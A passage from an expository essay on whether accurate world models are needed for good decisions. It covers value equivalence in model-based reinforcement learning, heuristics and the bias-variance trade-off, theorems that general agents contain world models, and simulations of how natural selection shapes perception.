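An agent that can't model everything may do better to model what matters for its goal. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are interchangeable. The definition uses a set of policies and a set of value functions, each of which gives every state a value. Two models are "value equivalent" if, for every policy and value function in those sets, they agree on the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state.

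Suppose a path leads half the time to a lake and half the time to a swimming pool, but a traveller's model says it always leads to the lake. This model is as good as the true one for a swimmer who likes both equally, but it would badly mislead an angler, who needs the lake.

As we add policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. In an environment with ten states, if we consider every action, ten sufficiently different value functions rule out every model but the true one. So an agent can ignore much of its environment if it has a single goal, but very little if it must handle many different goals exactly.

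Grimm and colleagues also proved that the model that predicts best overall may not be value equivalent, even when the agent could have learned one that is. In their experiments, agents learned from random actions in small games and control tasks. Some agents trained their models to predict transitions as accurately as possible, and others trained them to get values right. In one set of tests, the agents that trained for values did better in every comparison, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues suggest that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans in board games using a model trained to predict values and good moves.

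Decision-focused learning trains a model on the results of the decisions it leads to. Suppose one route to the station takes 30 minutes and another takes 32. One forecaster predicts 31.5 and 31 minutes, and another predicts 50 and 60. The first is far more accurate but sends the commuter along the slower route, while the second picks the faster one. The second forecaster is therefore better for a commuter who only wants the faster route. But a commuter who has 40 minutes to catch a train would wrongly conclude from the second forecast that they couldn't make it, and stay at home.

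Eysenbach and colleagues trained a model and a policy together to raise a lower bound on the expected reward. A method loosely based on this idea performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks where exploration was difficult.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize Versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization Versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares decision-focused training with estimating a model first and then deciding, for large amounts of data. Estimating first is better if the family of models under consideration includes the true one, but decision-focused training can do better if the true model is not in the family.

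### Tests on recent world models

Many recent AI systems learn to predict video, or a compressed version of it, and use these predictions to choose a robot's actions. *World-in-World* (2025) tested such models by how often they helped agents complete tasks. Success depended more on whether the predicted scene responded correctly to the agent's actions than on how realistic the images looked. Further training on records of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator.

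More training seems to help modestly. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), further training raised the success rate in 9 of 13 set-ups, and the clearest gain was 3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 6. On one task, a method that relied on agreement between models did 2.4 points better than a single model. Giving the single model three times as many candidate plans didn't remove this difference, because a wider search can still select plans that only look good due to that model's errors.

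Changing a model's training objective may not make the model better for planning. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) includes eight comparisons of a new objective with two alternatives, using 256 episodes per task, and none confirmed a benefit.

How an agent uses its model can also matter. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that latent world models can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined sequence. A model can also be useful when it isn't used to plan from scratch. Using one to choose among actions proposed by an existing robot policy improved that policy's performance on its main tasks and on close variants of them.

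None of this establishes how much prediction helps a robot overall. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), no current benchmark compares a robot that predicts before acting with a matched robot that doesn't, on the same tasks and measuring each ability separately. Such a benchmark would make the comparison between persons A and C from the first section.

High average accuracy may be the wrong target, because success often depends on a few steps. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of logging in to a website, where one error can ruin the task, while errors about pages the agent never visits may not matter.

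### When a cruder rule predicts better

The agent discussed so far already had a model. An agent that has to fit its model to limited data must also choose how much detail the model allows for, because a model that allows for more detail can predict less well.

Suppose a forager sells mushrooms from many spots and must promise a buyer the next day's yield from each one. The penalty is the square of the error. The average yield across all spots is 5 kilograms, and each spot's own average typically differs from this by 1 kilogram. The weather typically moves a day's yield 3 kilograms away from the spot's average. The forager could promise either each spot's past average or 5 kilograms everywhere.

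The first rule has no bias, since it is right on average for every spot, but it has high variance, because a few lucky days can push the estimate far from the truth. After n visits, its expected penalty is 3²/n, or 9/n. The second rule has no variance, since it doesn't use the records, but it has a bias of about 1 kilogram, so its penalty is about 1. A third rule averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the spot's own record as it gets longer. The best weight for that record is n/(n + 9). The table leaves out the penalty from the next day's weather, which no rule can avoid.

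| Visits to each spot | Spot's own average | 5 kg everywhere | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With fewer than nine visits, the forager does better to act as if all the spots were the same, although they aren't. The mixture always does best, but it requires knowing how much spots and weather vary.

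In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton use bias and variance to explain why simple rules succeed. One such rule, "take-the-best", can guess which of two cities is larger. It checks clues one at a time, such as whether a city has a major football team, starting with the most reliable. It picks a city as soon as a clue favours one, and ignores the remaining clues.

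One comparison covered 20 data sets on different subjects. Multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues together, best fitted the data used to build the models, with 77% correct against 75% for take-the-best. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Tallying, which counts the clues on each side, got 69%.

They also describe a test of how well shops and airlines can predict which customers will buy again. Some managers assume that customers who haven't bought anything for a set time, such as nine months, won't return. This rule was right about 83% of a clothing retailer's customers, against 75% for a complex statistical model. It was also three percentage points more accurate than the model for an airline, and equally accurate for an online music shop.

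Critics reply that regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that two simple rules, tallying and take-the-best, correspond to Bayesian reasoning with infinitely strong prior beliefs. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior beliefs. Methods between these extremes did best in all the paper's simulations. The simple rules beat regression because regression relied too heavily on the data, but ignoring the data completely was never best either.

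Gigerenzer and Brighton hold that each simple rule works in some environments and fails in others. To choose the right rule for an unfamiliar environment, someone therefore still needs to know something about it.

### Equal shares and optimal portfolios

Investors face the same problem. An investor who knew the average returns of the available assets and how they vary together could calculate the best mixture of risk and return, but investors have to estimate these figures. If an asset's monthly return typically varies by 5 percentage points, then after ten years of records its estimated average is still typically wrong by about half a point a month. An optimiser using these estimates then invests most heavily in assets that did well by luck, just as a planner favours plans that look good because of errors in its model.

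In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 methods of choosing a portfolio on seven datasets and found that none consistently did better than dividing the money equally among the assets. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they estimated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

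In their reply, *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argued that optimised portfolios had done badly because researchers estimated average returns from short recent periods. With longer records, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios outperformed equal division. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, combined equal division with more sophisticated methods. The combinations improved on those methods and beat equal division in most of their tests.

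In these results, equal division beat a complicated model with badly estimated numbers, so they don't count against a true model. An investor who knew the real probabilities could not expect to do worse by optimising than by dividing equally, because equal division is one of the portfolios they could choose. This is the same reasoning Good applied to free information. Equal division can even be the right choice given an accurate view, since an investor who knows that they can't tell the assets apart has no reason to favour any of them.

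A model can be more realistic in form yet less accurate in its predictions. A forager who correctly believes that spots differ, but has visited each only three times, predicts worse by estimating every difference than by ignoring them all. If "understanding" means having the right kind of model, more of it can make decisions worse until there are enough data to estimate the model's parameters well.

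### The cost of thinking

Like the exam scheduler in the last section, someone with a perfect model may still need a lot of calculation to find the best action. When thinking uses time or resources they need for other things, they can do better by stopping before they find it.

Suppose a traveller has a correct map of 99 paths and again gives each place a random score between 0 and 1, but now working out how much they would like a place takes effort that subtracts 0.02 points. If they consider all 99 places and choose the best, its expected score is 0.99, but the effort subtracts 1.98. They end up with an average of −0.99, far worse than the 0.5 they would expect from setting out at random.

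The traveller could decide in advance to consider six places and take the best, which leaves 0.86 − 0.12 = 0.74 after the effort. The traveller would do better still by taking the first place that scores at least 0.8. When the best score so far is b, considering one more place improves it by (1 − b)²/2 on average. At b = 0.8, this improvement is 0.02, which equals the effort of considering one more place, so there is no net gain from continuing. With this rule, the traveller considers five places on average and takes one that scores 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after the effort.

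The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of rule "satisficing", which means settling for the first option that is good enough. Here it makes the best use of the map, even though it looks less careful than a full comparison. The traveller still needs the map to tell which path leads to the place they have settled on.

Good also distinguished ordinary maximising of expected utility from a second type of rationality that allows for the time and effort that thinking takes. But working out how long to think also takes thought. The traveller had to calculate the threshold of 0.8, and could have asked first whether that calculation was worth doing. It is more likely to be worthwhile for someone who chooses a path every day and can use the same threshold for years than for someone who will choose only once, who may do better to guess.

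## Does success at many goals require an accurate model?

The simulation lemma in the last section showed that an agent that plans well with an accurate enough model will come close to the best possible result whatever its goal. We can also ask whether an agent that does well at many goals must have an accurate model. If so, habits and rules of thumb can't replace understanding for anyone who wants to pursue many goals.

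Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that success at many goals requires an accurate model, for a family of goals that take several steps. They were responding partly to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model of its surroundings.

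### The good regulator theorem

The best-known earlier attempt is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Its title states that any good regulator of a system must be a model of it. A regulator is anything, such as a thermostat, that responds to a changing system to control some outcome.

Conant and Ashby prove less than the title of their paper suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way rather than at random. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model, in which each action represents the state that triggers it.

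But the rule can prescribe the same action for every state. Suppose that closing all the shutters keeps a greenhouse at exactly 15 °C in any weather. A gardener who never opens them makes the temperature perfectly predictable. By Conant and Ashby's interpretation, the gardener's rule is a model of the weather, although the gardener doesn't need to know whether it is sunny or snowing. A predictable temperature can also be a bad one, since 15 °C might kill the gardener's orchids.

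In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage had proved a different kind of theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had particular beliefs and were maximising expected utility. But those beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. To prove that success requires accurate beliefs, we therefore have to assume that the agent succeeds, not just that its preferences are consistent.

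### What counts as success at many goals

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and an action taken in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each next state. The agent can also get from any state to any other, which excludes fatal mistakes, because a traveller who drowns can't get back to the dock.

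A simple goal is to bring about some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, such as reaching the dock, then boarding the ferry, then arriving on the island. The goal's depth, n, is the number of simple goals in the sequence, which is 3 in this example. Some goals can be achieved by completing either of two sequences.

The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

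### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a ferry reaches an island 70% of the time and otherwise turns back. A traveller must either ring a bell or light a lamp before taking the ferry ten times. They succeed if they ring the bell and reach the island at most six times, or if they light the lamp and reach it more than six times. The traveller can't influence the crossings, so they have the best chance of success by choosing the likelier alternative. We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of six.

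| Number, k | Chance of at most k crossings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Light the lamp |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Light the lamp |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Ring the bell |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Ring the bell |

A perfect traveller switches from the lamp to the bell at k = 7. Someone who knows nothing about the ferry can watch these choices, divide 7 by 10, and estimate that it crosses 70% of the time.

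This works even if the traveller is far from perfect. With a failure rate of 0.5, they may choose the less likely alternative whenever it is at least half as likely as the other, which is true at k = 6 and k = 7. So they might first ring the bell at k = 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

The general proof has the same structure. Let P be the true probability of a crossing, N the number of tries, and X the number of crossings.

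1. Let k* be the first number at which the agent chooses "at most k". At k* − 1 it chose "more than k". Since its failure rate is at most δ, each chosen alternative must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). So X has at least that probability of being k* or less, and at least that probability of being k* or more.
2. X averages NP, with a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the probability that X lies t or more standard deviations above its average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below it.
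3. Combining these facts, k* can't be more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from NP.
4. Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate k*/N. Each try takes two sub-goals, one to take the ferry and one for the result, and the first action takes another. So n = 2N + 1, and

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for a ferry that crosses half the time.

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
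|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

The limit must also hold for imperfect agents, so it is loose for perfect ones. A perfect agent switches at the median number of crossings, which differs from the average by at most one. At depth 51, which allows 25 tries, the estimate is therefore off by at most 1/25, or 0.04.

Rare events are harder to detect from an agent's choices. In the last section, a traveller chose between two villages without realising that one had a 1% chance of flooding each year. If we ask about floods over 25 years, the chance of having none is 78%, so a perfect agent always bets on "at most k", just as it would if it thought floods were impossible. Its choices would show no sign of the flood risk unless we asked about at least 69 years. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited skill or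 foresight may never need to learn about some unlikely events.

### Are these goals just questions in disguise?

For each probability we want to recover, the proof requires the agent to be good at only about as many either-or goals as there are values of k. Requiring so few goals makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes the conclusion less surprising, because asking someone to bet on whether a ferry will cross more than six times in ten is very close to asking how often it crosses.

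Few people have goals like that, but ordinary choices can depend on similar comparisons. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or go and find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding the engineer. An observer can learn little more from one such choice than which chance is higher. Estimating each probability precisely requires many choices, with different numbers of steps.

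The goals also require the agent to commit to a choice before it has seen the ferry run. If the traveller could take a hundred trips before choosing between the bell and the lamp, they wouldn't need to know anything at the start. Brooks's approach might work in such cases, though a traveller who used those trips well would have learned how often the ferry crosses by the time they chose.

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, which must be met at the very next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on what any single probability could be. Suppose the traveller can take either of two ferries and wants only to be on the island at the next step. If they take the first, it must be at least as likely to cross as the second, but both could cross 1% of the time or 99% of the time.

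An agent with immediate goals can succeed without an accurate model. But it may still need to know which action is best for each goal, and that is some understanding of the environment.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents first acted at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers then gave the agents either-or goals and estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error in these estimates over ten agents for each amount of experience.

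| Steps of experience | Goals up to 10 deep | Up to 50 deep | Up to 600 deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the method still worked fairly well. Using deeper goals stopped improving the results beyond a certain depth, presumably because the remaining errors were in the agents' own beliefs.

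However, each of these agents had already built a model from its wandering and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the researchers could recover a model from the agents' choices, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one by becoming competent.

### New goals and new environments

The agents discussed so far faced new goals in an unchanging environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt studied agents whose environment changes. They proved that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, which represents what causes what.

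Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changes in an environment takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose an inn flies a flag exactly on the days the ferry runs. The captain may sail when he sees the flag, or the innkeeper may raise it when she sees the ferry leave. While nothing changes, both explanations give the same predictions, so a traveller can plan equally well with either. If a storm carries off the flag, only a traveller who knows which explanation is right can tell whether the ferry will still sail.

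A model can be accurate enough for every goal in the current environment and still fail when that environment changes. This matters for the claim that understanding helps whatever the goal, since people usually hope their knowledge will still be useful if their circumstances change somewhat.

### Agents that are good on average or choose at random

The original theorem requires an agent to do reasonably well at every goal and never to choose at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed both conditions. An agent that chooses randomly between two alternatives loses, as a share of the best possible success rate,

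(chance of choosing the worse alternative) × (difference between the two success rates)/(better success rate)

At k = 5 in the ferry example, a traveller who rings the bell 10% of the time loses 0.1 × 0.70/0.85, or about 8%. An agent that loses little on average can't often make the wrong choice when one alternative is much better. So we can estimate P from how often it chooses each alternative at each value of k.

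This guarantee is weaker. If the agent's average loss is 5% and each goal has 100 tries, Nayebi's formula limits the average error to about 0.24, ignoring a small extra term. With 10,000 tries the limit is about 0.08, and no number of tries brings it below 0.05. An agent that only has to be good on average can still do very badly at a few goals, and so know little about the parts of the environment that matter for them.

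*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) still requires the agent to do well at every goal, but allows it to choose randomly. The failure rate then has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the bell and the lamp always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the ferry. Even for a perfect agent, the guaranteed error for a 50% ferry at depth 51 rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

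Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work well for agents that don't choose at random. We can ask the traveller to choose between r crossings in a row and s failures in a row. Suppose a perfect traveller would rather bet on three crossings in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on a single failure than on four crossings in a row. Then P³ is at least 1 − P, and P⁴ is at most 1 − P, so two choices are enough to place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

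### When the agent can't see everything

Cifuentes proved that the result for randomising agents still holds when thick fog keeps the traveller from ever seeing whether the ferry has reached the island. The goals are about where the ferry really goes, so a traveller who makes the right choice at the start can succeed without ever finding out. To choose correctly, they must still act in line with the true probability.

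Cifuentes accepts that the result depends on how we state the goals. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the underlying environment. The proof also assumes the agent has unlimited time, so wandering at random is good enough after its first choice. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

Nayebi explains that goals about observations are harder to use because different hidden environments can produce the same observations, so success at predicting observations doesn't reveal which environment is the real one. Nayebi proves instead that the agent's memory must differ between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. The traveller in the fog has to remember whatever helps predict the sounds and smells to come, but doesn't have to know where they come from.

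In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a related result about environments that look alike but require different actions. They tested it in ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and the agent knows which. But in half the runs, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to discover this.

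Agents that saw only their current position and goal succeeded 19% of the time. They would have reached 50% by committing to either arm, but they often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents that also saw their last few positions and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and agents with a longer-lasting memory network succeeded 75–78% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to tell from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On an agent's first visit to the fork, they did no better than chance, since the agent had no evidence yet. After the agent had tried one arm and returned, they were right 97–100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% for those without. For one type of memory network, they could also use the agent's memory to predict its next position at the fork with an error rate of 17%, compared with 46% when they ignored its memory.

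The theorem requires memory only where the difference affects which actions work well. If one action works well whether or not the controls are swapped, an agent can succeed without finding out whether they are.

### Accuracy only where the goals test it

Lu and colleagues doubt that any realistic agent meets the original theorem's conditions for very deep goals. They proved that no guarantee about failure rate holds at every goal depth for an agent that is imperfect, never chooses at random and considers only its current state and goal. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of completing each sub-goal would have less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing a chain of 500. The bottom row of the earlier table, with goals 5,001 deep, therefore describes agents that we are unlikely to encounter.

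One proposal is to examine an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If an agent does well at goals that depend only on how often a particular ferry crosses, it must be nearly right about that ferry, though it may be wrong about every other boat. But the examiner must already know the transition's true probability, and certifies the transition only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. The agent's knowledge of certified transitions is therefore accurate partly because of how the method selects them.

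Lu and colleagues also tested agents in a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took nearly the best route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck going in circles.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained a language model on directions for New York taxi rides. It gave good directions for ordinary trips, but the street map implied by its answers was incoherent, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours.

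This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because their theorem concerns many goals and giving directions for ordinary trips is a single task. The language model could do that task without an accurate map, but it struggled with detours. This doesn't prove that the inaccurate map caused the failures, since a system can also struggle because a situation is unfamiliar.

### Having a model and using it

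Richens and colleagues claim only that a competent agent's choices contain the information in a model, not that the agent uses a model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

A traveller could carry a book, written by someone else, that lists the best first step for every goal. Anyone could work out how often the ferry crosses by looking up the right goals, even though the traveller may never have thought about the ferry.

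One reply is that the book's author must have understood the ferry. Another is that the book would be impossibly long, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth. Storing the probabilities and calculating each answer when it is needed would take far less space. That is a good reason to expect capable agents to use models, but it isn't part of the proof.

An agent's choices can also reveal false beliefs. The forager who thought 90% of the mushrooms were edible would bet accordingly, and we could recover the 90% figure from those bets. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers an agent's own model whenever its choices are nearly the best according to that model. Only the agent's actual success guarantees that the model is close to the truth.

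The theorems also don't show that an accurate model is enough. An agent may understand its environment but plan badly, which will make it seem to know less than it does. Lu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about transitions that fail certification, because either the model or the planning could be at fault. In ForkWorld, Yamin and colleagues told two further types of agent whether the controls were swapped. The type without memory succeeded every time, but the type with a memory network succeeded only 78% of the time with the same information.

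## Does natural selection favour accurate perception?

The theorems in the last section concern agents that succeed at many goals. Natural selection favours success at only one, leaving offspring. Many vision scientists assume that accurate perception helps organisms do this, and that evolution has therefore made our senses mostly accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that accurate perception tends to die out, because organisms do better by registering only how good things are for them. Later simulations suggest that this can be true for an organism with one unchanging need, but that accurate perception usually does better when the same senses have to serve many different needs.

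Hoffman calls his view the interface theory of perception, after the desktop interface of a computer. A blue icon in the corner of the screen helps someone open a file, but the file itself isn't blue or in the corner of the computer. Hoffman thinks our experience of objects, and even of space and time, similarly guides our actions without resembling what is really there.

### Seeing payoffs instead of quantities

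*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. As an invented example, suppose pools have salt levels from 1 to 6, all equally common, and eggs laid at these levels produce 1, 6, 8, 8, 6 and 1 tadpoles. The frog finds two pools at random and chooses one.

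| What the frog sees | Average number of tadpoles |
|---|---|
| No difference between pools | 5.00 |
| Level 1 as red, levels 2–6 as green | 5.67 |
| Levels 1 and 6 as red, levels 2–5 as green | 6.33 |
| The exact level | 6.56 |

The frog in the second row registers quantity, since green always means more salt than red. No other cutoff between "less" and "more" would give it more tadpoles. The frog in the third row registers payoff. Its green pools produce 7 tadpoles on average and its red pools produce 1. At least one of the two pools is green 8/9 of the time, so this frog averages 8/9 × 7 + 1/9 × 1 = 6.33 tadpoles. It does better than the frog in the second row, even though it can't tell the freshest water from the saltiest.

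By Blackwell's theorem, exact vision is still at least as good as either two-colour system for every goal. But neither two-colour system is a garbling of the other, so which of them is better depends on the goal. Hoffman's argument therefore holds only if more accurate perception uses more resources or if perception is limited in detail.

### Simulated contests

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, simulated contests of this kind. Pairs of organisms took turns choosing among three territories, each holding 1 to 100 units of a resource. The payoff was highest at 50 units and fell on either side. Some organisms saw the exact quantity, some saw three colours ranked by quantity, and some saw three colours ranked by payoff. Organisms with higher payoffs left more offspring.

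The table shows average payoffs against an opponent with exact vision. In the last column, seeing and using exact quantities reduces an organism's payoff by 10%. The reduction is much smaller for three-colour organisms because they process less information.

| What the organism sees | Free perception | Costly perception |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | 63.4 | 57.0 |
| Three colours, ordered by quantity | 58.1 | 57.7 |
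| Three colours, ordered by payoff | 60.8 | 60.4 |

When perception carried no penalty, organisms with exact vision took over the population. When exact vision reduced their average payoff by more than about 4.3%, the organisms that saw payoffs took over. This threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories, and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory, because there was more to look at.

Good's theorem covers only evidence that takes no time or energy to gather, so these results don't contradict it. The researchers chose how much time and energy detailed vision takes in their simulations, so the results don't show how much it takes in real animals. Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction, not that it always does. They list several ways in which their simulations are simpler than nature, such as an environment that never changes and organisms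 that never learn.

Among organisms with three-colour vision, those that saw payoffs always did better than those that saw quantities, even when the penalties were low. But every organism in these contests had the same single goal throughout its life.

### What the "fitness beats truth" theorem compares

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2017), Prakash, Stephens and colleagues tried to show that the result is general. They considered two organisms that receive the same sensations. The "Truth" organism works out which state of the world is most likely to have caused each sensation, and acts as if that state were certain. The "Fitness-only" organism averages the payoff over all the states that could have caused the sensation.

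In their example, an organism must choose between two items of food by the sensation each causes. There are three kinds of food, worth 20, 4 and 3 points.

| | Worth 20 | Worth 4 | Worth 3 | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sensation | 8% | 69% | 23% | 5.0 |
| Second sensation | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.6 |

The Truth organism takes the first sensation to mean the 4-point food and the second to mean the 3-point food, so it chooses the first and averages 5.0. The Fitness-only organism chooses the second and averages 6.6.

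The Fitness-only organism can never do worse on average when it chooses first, because it by definition picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Prakash and colleagues add that Fitness-only will drive Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) if payoffs and prior probabilities are picked at random, where n is the number of possible sensations. The probability is therefore at least 78% for 10 sensations and 98% for 100. The exact figures are doubtful, because the proof treats the two organisms' preferred options as unrelated, although both use the same probabilities and payoffs.

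A bigger problem is that "Truth" is an odd name for the losing strategy. Both organisms know how likely each state of the world is. The loser considers only the most likely state, while the winner maximises expected utility, as Good recommended. The theorem is a good reason not to treat our best guess as certain, but it doesn't show that knowing less about the world is an advantage.

Prakash and colleagues explain that they had to give both organisms the same knowledge in order to compare them, and that they reject the idea that perception estimates states of the objective world. They could add that the winning organism doesn't have to calculate anything. If payoffs stay the same for long enough, selection can produce organisms that prefer the second sensation.

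This works less well when payoffs change within a lifetime. Prakash and colleagues say that their theorem covers changing payoffs too, because both organisms face the same payoffs at any given moment. But the Fitness-only organism has to work out a new average each time the payoffs change, using the probabilities of the states of the world. An organism that had merely inherited a liking for the second sensation couldn't do this.

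### One pair of eyes for many goals

Hoffman's definition of fitness allows for changing goals, because fitness depends on the organism's state and on what it is doing. The same pool can be worth a lot to a frog with eggs to lay and little to a hungry one. Hoffman and Singh (2012) doubted that serving more goals would make perception more accurate, but said the question would stay open until somebody modelled it.

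Berke and colleagues imagine that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that the best larvae live in fresh water. Suppose the six salt levels provide 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 points of food, a tadpole is worth 1 point, and the frog spends half its time on each task. It always knows which task it is doing and can prefer red for one and green for the other, but each pool looks the same to it during both tasks.

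| Levels seen as red | Levels seen as green | Eggs | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 2–5 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
| 1–3 | 4–6 | 5.00 | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| 1–2 | 3–6 | 5.50 | 6.33 | 5.92 |

The frog that sees only how good a pool is for eggs is no better than chance at finding food, because its red and green pools both provide 5 points on average. The six salt levels can be divided between two colours in 31 ways. The two best ways for this frog both give one colour to the lower salt levels and the other to the higher levels. One, shown in the bottom row, separates levels 1–2 from levels 3–6, and its mirror image separates levels 1–4 from levels 5–6.

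Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each simulated organism saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as one of two colours. It inherited this colouring from its parent, with occasional mutations, and couldn't change it. The organism made 100 choices in its lifetime. Before each choice, the computer drew one goal from a fixed list, and each goal had its own payoff for every quantity. The organism knew the current goal and chose the colour with the higher expected payoff. Organisms with higher total payoffs tended to leave more offspring.

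Berke and colleagues used lists of between 1 and 2,000 goals. For each list length, they ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 1,000 organisms and 1,500 generations per run. Like Hoffman's group, they called a colouring accurate if all the quantities of one colour were smaller than all those of the other. Only about 1% of the possible colourings meet this condition.

| Goals on the list | Runs in which the commonest colouring was accurate |
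|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Whether natural selection favours accuracy depends more on how different an animal's goals are than on how many it has. These numbers come from goals that Berke and colleagues picked at random, so many of them were nearly the same. An animal with more varied goals may not need hundreds. In another set of simulations, they used only two goals and varied how much the payoffs overlapped. When the payoffs overlapped by more than 99%, about 10% of the runs produced accurate colourings. The figure rose to 91% at roughly 50% overlap and 100% at roughly 10% overlap.

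An organism counts as seeing accurately here even if it can only tell whether there are more than five units of a resource. The simulations show that limited vision comes to follow the order of quantities, not that it becomes detailed.

The result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If a pool looked different to a frog when it was hungry than when it was ready to lay eggs, each task could have its own payoff-tuned vision. Berke and colleagues think human perception doesn't work this way, since optical illusions persist when we know about them, but they acknowledge that other psychologists disagree. They also expect payoff-tuned vision to survive in an animal that can perceive more separate features than it has tasks, because the animal could devote one feature to each task.

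### Which differences does an organism need to see?

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proved a theorem that formalises the result of these simulations. An organism senses the state of the world through a fixed set of percepts and has to estimate the payoff for whichever task it faces. When two states share a percept, its estimates suffer exactly when at least one of its tasks gives those states different payoffs. If the organism has enough percepts, the best possible perception therefore distinguishes exactly those states whose payoffs differ in at least one task.

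For the frog that only lays eggs, levels 1 and 6 are equivalent, as are 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. A frog that saw only three colours, one for each pair, would average 6.56 tadpoles, the same as a frog with exact vision. When the frog also has to find food, no two levels are equivalent, so it needs six colours to estimate every payoff correctly. Adding a task can increase the number of differences that matter but never reduce it.

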